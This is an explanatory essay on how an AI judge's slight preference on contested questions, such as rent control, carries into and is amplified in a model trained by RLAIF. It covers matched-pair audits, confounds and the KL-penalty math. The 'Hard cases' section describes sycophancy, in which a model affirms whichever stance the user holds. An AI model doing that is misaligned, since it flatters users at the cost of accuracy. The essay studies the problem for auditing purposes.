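# How a model trained by an AI judge can pick up the judge's opinions, and how to detect it

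## How an AI judge trains a model, and what counts as an echo

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using ratings from a second AI model instead of a person. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the model that rates its answers is the *judge*. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answers the judge tends to rate highly. This usually makes its answers clearer or safer, but it can also change the opinions they express. If the judge rates one side of a contested question slightly higher, the policy may move towards that side, even though nobody chose it and no instruction mentions it.

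The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness by picking the better of two answers according to a written principle. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF-trained summariser to the model it started from 71% of the time, and the RLHF-trained one 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

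Low cost was another major reason AI feedback became common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, and describes RLAIF as a default method. He adds that, as a rule of thumb, human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse.

### One training step

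Take an adviser model that a city council consults, and the question "Should our city adopt rent control?" One step of RLAIF on that question goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers. It samples its words at random from its own probabilities, so the answers differ: some favour rent control, some oppose it, some lay out both sides.
2. The judge reads each answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10.
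3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the others less.

Suppose the policy writes four equally well-argued answers, two for rent control and two against, and the judge gives 7.2 to each answer in favour and 7.0 to each answer against. The answers in favour score above the average of 7.1, so the update pushes the policy a little towards rent control. A gap of 0.2 looks like noise on any single answer, but if it is consistent, its effect adds up over thousands of steps on this and similar questions instead of cancelling out as noise would.

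### Where the score comes from

The simplest arrangement is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model with instructions to grade. In the version that Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using the single score it would print, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that would print "7" for both sides of the rent-control question can still average 7.2 for one and 7.0 for the other before rescaling, and the training algorithm receives that difference. Someone checking for bias will miss it if they read only the printed scores.

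The other arrangement puts a *reward model* between the judge and the model being trained. A language model compares pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score individual answers. Lee and colleagues showed the labelling model two answers and used its probabilities for "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, because order alone can sway the choice. Their smallest labelling model favoured the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and their largest did so in 18%. The reward model then learns scores r such that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a preference of about 55 to 45.

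Once the reward model has been trained, the labelling model is no longer used, and the reward model judges the policy's answers during training. It learned imperfectly from the labels. Lee and colleagues point out that it can also become outdated, because it learned from answers the policy wrote at the start and must later score answers that look quite different. An auditor should therefore test the reward model itself, not just the model that labelled its data.

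### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those exact words. SFT uses no scores. It typically comes first, and the model it produces is often the *starting policy* for later stages.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a model using scores for its answers. A second network predicts each answer's score, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. A clipping rule limits how much any one update gains from changing an answer's probability.

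Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the predicting network and compares the answers in a group with each other. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Groups often have about eight answers.

When answers differ only in stance, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO treat a slight bias the same as a strong one. In the rent-control group the mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the four answers get +1, +1, −1 and −1. They would have got the same values from a strongly partisan judge that scored them 9, 9, 5 and 5. Real groups also vary in quality, which raises the standard deviation and weakens the effect. Murphy describes a variant, Dr GRPO, that leaves the division out.

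Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and a judge's bias enters through those labels. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers.

Training on a reward alone can push a policy into strange territory, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*. The policy then maximises

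average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL term takes answers the policy now writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become since the start. A smaller β lets the reward move the policy further. As of 2026 most implementations use this penalty, according to Lambert, and DPO has the same β built into its loss. Notation varies, which is a trap for anyone comparing papers: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the weight as 1/β, so in their formulas a *larger* β means more movement.

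### Stance, drift and lean

A *stance* is the position an answer takes on a contested question: support, neutral or oppose. A policy gives different answers on different tries, so it has a distribution of stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates this distribution by sampling five answers to each question, having GPT-4o assign each answer a probability for each stance, and averaging over the answers and questions on a topic. It excludes purely factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is. Suppose the adviser model starts at 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% oppose on rent control.

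*Drift* is a change in that distribution between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), whatever the cause. Bhatia and colleagues measure it for each stance by subtracting the earlier share from the later one. If the adviser ends training at 62% support, 18% neutral and 20% oppose, its drift is +0.22 for support, −0.02 for neutral and −0.20 for oppose.

A model's opinions can shift during fine-tuning even without a judge. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its responses on immigration rose by 0.38. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 0.15. Both runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with no judge, so a change in opinion after training isn't enough to show that a judge caused it.

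A *lean* belongs to the judge. It is the judge's tendency to score one stance above another when the answers are otherwise equally good. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes an AI judge's reward as the true reward plus a bias term, R_AI = R* + δ, with a taste for wordiness or confidence as examples of δ. A lean is the case where δ depends on the stance. For rent control:

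lean = δ(support) − δ(oppose) = 7.2 − 7.0 = 0.2 points.

Lean is the difference between the scores a judge gives the two answers in a matched pair. A judge that adds half a point to every answer has no lean, and GRPO would subtract the half point anyway. For a judge that compares pairs, the equivalent measure is how far its choices depart from 50–50 on matched pairs, averaged over both orders of presentation.

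A judge's lean is easy to confuse with a mistake about where the middle lies. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judge models place control answers on a political scale, with left positive and right negative. On average, they placed a clearly left-leaning answer at 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one at −62.3, and a balanced one at 15.5, somewhat left of centre. This classification error doesn't show that the judges would *reward* the left-leaning answer more, but it does suggest that "neutral" depends partly on who is labelling.

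### Echo and amplification

An *echo* is a change in the policy's stances towards those the judge rewards, caused by the judge's scores. Three conditions must all hold:

- the judge has a lean on the question;
- the policy's stances move in the direction of that lean;
- the judge's scores caused the move.

Causation is the hardest requirement to show. It means that the policy would have moved less if the judge had scored both stances alike, with the same training, starting policy and prompts. Suppose the adviser's support share rises by 0.22 under the real judge and by 0.05 in a second run with the judge's lean removed. Then the echo is about 0.17, and the other 0.05 is drift from other sources.

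*Amplification* is a shift that leaves the policy more one-sided than the judge or the feedback that trained it. Suppose the judge picks the pro-rent-control answer in 55% of matched pairs. After training, 62% of the adviser's answers support rent control and 20% oppose it, so 76% of the answers that take a side are in favour, compared with the judge's 55%.

The objective rewards the policy for scoring highly, not for matching the judge's 55–45 split, and the answer in favour always scores highest. Only the KL penalty and the finite length of training limit how far the policy shifts towards always giving that answer. The size of the shift for a given lean and β can be calculated. Lee and colleagues warn in their impact statement that biases may pass from the labelling model into the preferences, and that the trained policy may amplify them further.

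Bai and colleagues found a related problem. When their judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Forcing the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. They studied harmlessness rather than politics, so this result is only suggestive for opinions.

### Hard cases

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming the user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a sycophantic model supports rent control when a tenant asks and opposes it when a landlord asks, whereas a model that echoes its judge leans toward the judge's opinion in both answers.

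Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, built a test that separates an echo from sycophancy. They asked 13 models for opinions on 450 short news items about policy dilemmas under four conditions: the item alone, the item with a description of the user's political type, the item with a first-person opinion, and the item with both. The answers to the item alone are the baseline, and an echo would appear as a change in that baseline after training. Sycophancy appears as a difference between the baseline and the answers under the other conditions. The two can shift separately. When the researchers assigned models a political persona, the baseline shifted a lot, but the response to users shifted much less. Susceptibility to stated opinions also didn't predict susceptibility to identity labels, so an auditor has to test both cues.

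A careless test can lead to mistaking learned agreement with users for an echo of the judge's opinions. If the judge rewards agreement with the user and most of the training questions come from tenants, the policy may drift towards rent control on average even though the judge has no lean on it. Checking the judge on questions that reveal nothing about the user should show that it has no such lean.

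**A policy that copies the judge's style.** Judges reward more than content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the phrasing of particular model families regardless of quality, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents a preference for excessive agreement, wordiness and vagueness. Bai and colleagues' over-trained models began telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". If the adviser picks up such habits but its shares of support, neutral and oppose stay the same, there is no echo. Vagueness is harder to separate from opinion, because a vague enough answer takes no side. A judge that rewards vagueness may therefore raise the neutral share without favouring any stance. Showing the judge clear neutral answers next to equally clear partisan ones tests whether it favours neutrality itself.

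A policy can drift toward one side of an issue because the evidence favours that side, and this drift is not an echo. If the judge rewards accurate use of evidence and the better-supported answers fall mostly on one side, its scores will move the policy that way. The judge has no lean in this case, so the gap in scores should vanish once the answers on both sides are equally accurate and well argued.

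The definition is weakest here because it depends on someone being able to write equally good answers for both sides. Whether rent control reduces new building is at least partly an empirical question, and an answer that gets it wrong is worse. Whether the city should adopt rent control also depends on how much weight to give current tenants relative to future ones, and matched answers are possible on that part. It helps to split a question into its empirical and value parts before testing the judge.

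**A developer may write the stance into the judge's instructions.** Bai and colleagues gave their judge 16 written principles, one drawn at random for each comparison, and expected that the same method could set a model's tone or persona. A developer could also write "prefer answers that protect tenants". If the adviser then moves towards rent control, all three conditions hold and the result is an echo, even though the developer intended it. Whether it is also a fault is a separate question.

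It can be less clear whether a lean was intended. Lambert describes the newer practice of giving the judge a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each prompt, often by another language model. Whoever approved a criterion such as "explains how the policy would protect tenants" might have seen it as a test of completeness, but it could still give more points to answers that favor one side. Scoring the same answers with and without that criterion shows whether the lean comes from the instructions or from the judge model itself.

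## Finding out which opinions the judge rewards

An auditor can measure a judge's lean before training starts, since this requires only the judge and some answers for it to score. The auditor has the judge score matched pairs of answers that are meant to differ only in stance, and the main difficulty is making sure they don't differ in other ways.

### The matched-pair audit

For the city's adviser model, an audit of the judge on housing policy would go like this:

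1. Write a large set of value questions on the topic, such as "Should the city put the security of current tenants ahead of the choices open to future ones?" Keep empirical questions in a separate set.
2. For each question, write one answer in support, one neutral and one opposed, with the same length, layout, number of reasons and degree of confidence.
3. Score every answer with the exact prompt and settings that training will use. If the judge compares pairs, show it each pair in both orders.
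4. For each topic, report how often the judge picks the supporting answer and the average difference between the two scores, with a margin of error on both.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) ran much of this procedure on five models, using questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to US immigration policy. One copy of a model wrote an answer of at most 100 words for each side, a second checked that neither answer conceded the other side's case, and a third judged them. They alternated which side came first and repeated the judging three times. When they tried one-word answers ("Yes" against "No") with GPT-4o, the judge gave both very low scores, so an audit needs answers with some substance.

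Step 3 requires the exact prompt because small changes to it can greatly change a judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put worked examples in the prompt of a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the judge accepted 82% of answers on one dataset, about 27 points more than with the other sets of examples. An equal skew towards rejection had no matching effect. If the prompt for the adviser's judge includes graded examples, and the ones graded as good happen to favour tenants, an audit that leaves out the examples could miss the judge's lean towards tenants.

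Order matters for any judge that compares two answers. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time, regardless of stance. If the answer supporting rent control always comes first, the judge appears to favour that side by 60 to 40. Showing each pair in both orders brings the figure back to 50%. A reward model usually scores each answer alone, so there is no order to swap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that, for this reason, five of the nine tests in one standard catalogue of judge biases don't apply to reward models.

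A prompted judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the same comparisons repeatedly and found flip rates between 0% and 46% on a dozen questions about writing, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. A single verdict per pair is therefore weak evidence of what the judge prefers.

The two figures to report are simple averages:

preference rate = (wins for support + ½ × ties) / comparisons

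score gap = average of (score for support − score for oppose)

The score gap should use the judge's probability-weighted score if training does. Radharapu and colleagues compared printed scores, which can hide a small lean.

Detecting a small lean takes many pairs. The standard error of a preference rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent pairs. With 100 pairs that is 5 percentage points, so a judge that truly prefers support 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one. An 80% chance of detecting such a lean at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 780 pairs. Scoring the same pair ten times averages out the judge's inconsistency but not the quirks of that pair's wording.

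### How length and quality pass for a lean

Suppose the judge has no opinion on rent control but adds 0.1 points for every 20 words beyond the first 100. The auditor's supporting answers are 140 words long and the opposing ones are 100. The judge scores them 7.2 and 7.0, and a real 0.2-point preference for supporting rent control would produce the same gap between answers of equal length. The table compares this judge with one that gives the same length bonus and also adds 0.2 points for supporting rent control.

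| Answers compared | Judge with no lean | Judge with a lean of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support 140 words, oppose 100 | 7.2 − 7.0 = 0.2 | 7.4 − 7.0 = 0.4 |
| Both 100 words | 7.0 − 7.0 = 0 | 7.2 − 7.0 = 0.2 |
| Support 100 words, oppose 140 | 7.0 − 7.2 = −0.2 | 7.2 − 7.2 = 0 |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, because the judge has a real lean that the test misses. Writing a short and a long version of each side and comparing every pairing of opposing versions fixes this. Averaging the top and bottom rows gives the correct values, 0 for the fair judge and 0.2 for the biased one.

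The same arithmetic applies to quality. If the supporting answers each cite a concrete local case and the judge gives 0.2 points for a concrete case, the gap is again 0.2. But quality can't be counted like words, and using another language model to check it is risky. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments for and against a policy, which the original human studies had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models did not reliably rate the strong ones higher. It is probably safer to ask supporters of rent control whether the supporting answer makes their case well, and to ask opponents the same about the opposing answer.

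Other differences are easier to overlook. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases, including length, appeals to authority and assertive tone, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays that made common arguments with essays that made unusual ones, across 102 public debates. All six evaluators it tested, including two reward models, favoured the common arguments. A judge instructed to rate argument quality did so by about 62 to 38. So if an auditor pairs a familiar argument for rent control, about displaced tenants, with an obscure one against it, about property tax assessments, a preference for the first may reflect its familiarity. The judge instructed to rate argument quality also picked model-written essays over human-written ones 96% of the time when both made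 the same argument. An auditor who takes one side from newspaper columns and has a model write the other will mostly measure this preference for model-written text.

### Comparing a reward model with public opinion

Matched pairs show the difference in score between two answers. Many survey questions offer four or five answers, and for those it is useful to convert a reward model's scores into a distribution of opinion. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models, mainly using 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

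Elle gave each reward model a question q together with each possible answer c, recorded the score r(q, c), and applied a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′.

A softmax converts a reward model's scores into shares. If the model scores answers supporting rent control, neutral on it and opposing it at 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, their shares are 38%, 31% and 31%. With only two answers, A's share is σ(r_A − r_B), the preference probability used to train reward models.

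The next step compares those shares with the public's. For answers that fall in a natural order, Elle used

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance: how much of the distribution has to move, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it has to go. Alignment runs from 0 to 1. If the townspeople split 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% oppose, W is about 0.11 for the reward model above and its alignment is 0.94.

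How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by alignment varied much less between models. Elle ranked the groups for each reward model, and the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was higher for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

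The alignment figure is a poor way to detect leans, however, because it uses a softmax, which depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model that gives all three rent-control answers the same score has an alignment of 0.93 with the same town, almost the same as the leaning model's 0.94. Multiplying the leaning model's scores by ten keeps their order but lowers its alignment to 0.66. A high value can therefore mean that a reward model barely distinguishes between the answers. Scale also matters in training that maximises score minus a KL penalty, because the result depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as on which is higher. Elle's argument that reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same trained model is therefore too strong for this kind of training.

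Elle also checked whether reward models favour declining to answer, using a test of social stereotypes in which one option for each question was that the answer is unknown. One reward model, Beaver, never gave that option its top score, while a small model from the OpenAssistant project tended to prefer it. Each reward model should therefore be tested separately for whether it pushes a policy towards neutral answers.

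Telling a reward model whose point of view to take, for example by adding "consider this as a landlord would" to its input, probably won't correct a lean in its scores. Elle tried three kinds of prompt across 180 groups: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the group's trait with the answer filled in. The prompts changed the scores only slightly (effects between 0.06 and 0.15), and most reward models matched the target group better without them. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and a prompted judge, which does follow instructions, may respond differently.

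### Left and right statements, and training on truth

The best-known matched-pair audit of reward models is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, with instructions to keep style and length as similar as possible. They then scored the statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was wider for larger models, although the three also differed in their training data.

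Two of those reward models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, are also among Elle's seven, which on average best matched Southerners and people with less schooling. The two results suggest quite different politics for these models, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since one measures a gap between two statements and the other measures resemblance to survey answers.

Fulay and colleagues then asked whether the left lean came from subjective human preferences. They trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. The four datasets covered encyclopaedia facts, school science, questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. They used each dataset with three sizes of the Pythia language model, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the reward model scored the left-leaning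 political statements higher on average.

They tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the truth datasets contained politics. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, but the lean appeared even after they removed those items. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. A simple model that sees only runs of three words would pick up the same cue. Such a model showed a similar pattern on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style is a likely cause for one dataset in four.

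Several explanations for the gap are still possible. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which topics are politically charged. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have written one side better. Some pairs may also differ in accuracy. A left-leaning statement on climate change, for example, may contain more established science than its partner, and a gap caused by that difference is not a political lean.

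The breakdown by topic fits a mixture of causes better than a uniform political preference. For the ordinary reward models, the regression has an overall term of −0.52, where negative means higher scores for the left, and a correction for each topic. The correction for climate change is −0.86, which brings the total to about −1.4. The correction for taxation is +0.64, which leaves a small net preference for the right. The truth-trained reward models also favoured the right on taxation, and did so more clearly on the death penalty. A single score averaged over all topics would have hidden these reversals.

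### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of the reward model's values come from that original language model. The study covered ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

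Their method needs no hand-written answers. They posed a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary (the words and word fragments it builds text from) as the reply, to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

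To test whether this result held more generally, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and a validated list of 263 words that psychologists class as *agency* (success, skill, freedom) or *communion* (love, friendship, family). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a little under medium. The difference was larger at the top of the rankings, where the ten best answers included an average of 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based ones. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same split, even before any instruction training.

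The researchers then trained reward models themselves, changing only the base model. With 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed only during the first third of training. When they used subsets of different sizes from a larger dataset, the two versions came close together with about 100,000 pairs or more. But that is not a safe threshold, because reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A pair of reward models from other developers, trained with a method that deliberately preserves more of the original language model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

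Scores for single words don't directly show how a reward model would score arguments about rent control, and either side of that debate can appeal to agency or communion. For example, a landlord's freedom to set rents and a tenant's freedom to stay put are both agency arguments. The work does show that two reward models can learn from identical labels and still reward different values. An auditor therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the developer changes the base model, even if the preference data stay the same.

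### Whether judges favour views they share

A judge's own opinions may not predict which answers it rewards, so asking it what it thinks of rent control can't replace testing it with matched pairs. *PoliticsBench* chose its three judges from the right, left and middle of the models it had tested so that their politics would offset one another. The judges agreed closely about where answers belonged on the political scale (agreement of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect), so their own politics made little visible difference to how they classified answers.

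But a judge's own stance is hard to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models gave left-leaning answers to standard political questionnaires, then moved right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the shift to the left for a left-leaning asker. Such questionnaires therefore partly measure a model's guess about who is asking. The stance a model expresses also depends on the task. Radharapu and colleagues found that models that called a question debatable when answering it often picked a side when comparing two answers to it. For example, a judge may decline to take a position on rent control when asked directly, but still reward answers that favor one side.

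Studies of AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner, bear more directly on agreement. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first measured the beliefs of four models on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated, sometimes arguing for their own belief and sometimes against it.

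The researchers showed GPT-5-chat two arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. For all four debaters, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. This would be evidence against the idea that judges reward agreement if GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' beliefs, but nobody measured what it believed. If it held the opposite beliefs, it was rewarding agreement. The result also suggests that when one model writes both halves of a matched pair, the half it disagrees with may come out better.

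But in the same experiments, the debates themselves were judged by a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and however they argued. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal. They may be right, but they did not measure that judge's beliefs either. Some positions are also easier to defend than others, so even a judge with no view of its own would keep picking the side with the better case.

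In a follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge which of two statements was correct, showed it a debate, and asked again. In some runs they also planted a belief in the judge's instructions, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief picked the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. With a true belief, the figures were 91% and 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more under false beliefs, from 4% to 20%, but most of its verdicts still matched the planted belief.

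This is good evidence that a view written into a judge's prompt can override the arguments it is given, but weaker evidence about opinions the judge already holds. A model may treat a planted belief as an instruction, and the questions were factual, so the judge had to decide which statement was true, not which answer was better. Without planted beliefs, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 went from 85% correct to 90% after the debates, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, so it clearly often abandoned its initial answers.

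A judge can also favour one side without having any view on the issue. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, specificity and empathy. Nineteen of the judges gave usable attribute comparisons. When two of them disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Much of the disagreement seemed to lie in how much each attribute counted. The researchers estimated those weights from each judge's choices with the model

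probability of picking answer A ≈ σ(b + w·d),

where d lists which answer has more of each attribute, w holds the judge's weights and b is a constant. The weights were stable within a judge but differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Cao and colleagues studied the qualities of answers, not political stances, but the mechanism carries over easily. If answers in favour of rent control tend to describe families facing eviction, a judge that puts a high weight on empathy will score them higher, whatever answer it would give to the question itself. An auditor can test for this by adding a stance term to the model:

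probability of picking answer A ≈ σ(b + w·d + λs),

with s = 1 when A supports rent control and B opposes it, and s = −1 the other way round. If λ is close to zero once the attributes are in, the preference runs through qualities such as empathy. If λ stays large, the judge is responding to the stance itself or to something the attributes leave out. The second possibility is real: even when two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, at least 20 of them, they picked different winners 14.5% of the time.

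To test whether the judge rewards agreement with its own opinions, the auditor also asks it for its stance on each question, several times and in several wordings, and checks whether the answers it favors match that stance from question to question. The questions should include some where the judge's stance is left-leaning and some where it is right-leaning. Otherwise, a general preference for left-leaning answers would look the same as a preference for answers that match the judge's own opinions.

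The policy's answers won't be matched during training, so answers that take different stances may also differ in other qualities the judge rewards. To measure this, it helps to sample a few hundred answers from the starting policy, sort them by stance and score them as well. If the supporting answers score 0.5 higher in that sample and 0.2 higher in the matched pairs, the remaining 0.3 comes from qualities that accompany support in the policy's own writing, and training will reward those too.

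## Calculating how far training will enlarge the judge's lean

Once an auditor has measured a judge's lean, they can calculate how far training could move the policy. The only other inputs are the weight β on the KL penalty and how often the starting policy takes each stance. The shift is often surprisingly large. For example, a judge that picks one side in 55% of equal pairs can turn an evenly split policy into one that takes that side 88% of the time.

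### The exponential formula

Training with a KL penalty aims for the highest average score minus β times the KL term. For any one question, exactly one distribution of answers reaches that maximum:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(score/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the formula in this form. Formulas from Shapira and colleagues, whose β is the inverse of this one, appear below in the same notation.

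The proof is short. Call the distribution on the right π*. Taking logarithms gives score = β log(π*/starting policy) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Z is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one stance is compared with another. If the answers differ only in stance,

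odds after training = odds before × exp(score gap/β).

If a judge prefers the supporting answer in 55% of equal pairs, a reward model that learns this preference scores supporting answers ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 higher. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a supporting answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the city's adviser model supported rent control in half its answers before training, it will support it in 88% afterward. If it started at 1%, it will end at 7%.

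| Judge's preference | β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.01 | about 520 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Most audits would pass the judge in the third row, because detecting a 51% preference with the matched-pair audit would take nearly 20,000 pairs. But at β = 0.01, training with this judge could make an evenly split policy take one side almost every time.

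The penalty does little to stop this because even a complete change of stance adds little KL. Going from 50% support to 100% adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of KL, which at β = 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.069. Half the answers change stance and score 0.20 more each, so the average score rises by 0.10. The objective is therefore higher at 100% support than at 50%, and it is higher still at 88%.

At β = 1, a policy that starts evenly split would end at 55%, the same as the judge. Any smaller β amplifies the judge's lean, so the policy ends up more one-sided than the judge. To keep the adviser at or below 60% support with this judge, a developer would need a β of at least about 0.5.

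An auditor needs the score exactly as it enters the training objective, because it is easy to get the units wrong. The 0.20 above is a gap in a reward model's scores. A prompted judge that gives 7.2 and 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10 also has a gap of 0.2, but if the developer rescales its scores to lie between −1 and 1, as Lee and colleagues did, the gap shrinks to 0.044. At β = 0.1, the adviser would then go from 50% to 61%, rather than to 88%.

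Repeated training compounds the effect. If the developer runs a second round with the same judge, using the trained model as the new starting policy, the odds grow by another factor of 7.4 and the adviser reaches 98%.

### The two-outcome proposition

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result directly in terms of preferences. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO gives A a probability proportional to

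starting probability of A × p^(1/β),

and B a probability proportional to its own starting probability times (1 − p)^(1/β). This follows from the exponential formula, because the reward model learns a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)).

According to Slocum and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the ratio of preferences to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, a ratio of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 this becomes 4^10, or about a million to one, so a policy that started evenly split between the two answers ends up giving the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Their raters are people, but the calculation depends only on the labels, so it applies equally to an AI judge.

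Some of this amplification is useful. If a judge picks the clearer of two answers only 80% of the time because it is careless, the developer still wants the policy to write the clearer answer every time. Slocum and colleagues, in whose data raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, similarly note that favouring the majority removes noise where disagreement is random error. But the formula amplifies a 55% preference by the same amount whether it comes from an opinion or from a noisy judgement of quality. Raising β to protect the range of opinions therefore also weakens what the policy learns about writing well, which is why Slocum and colleagues propose changing the KL term instead.

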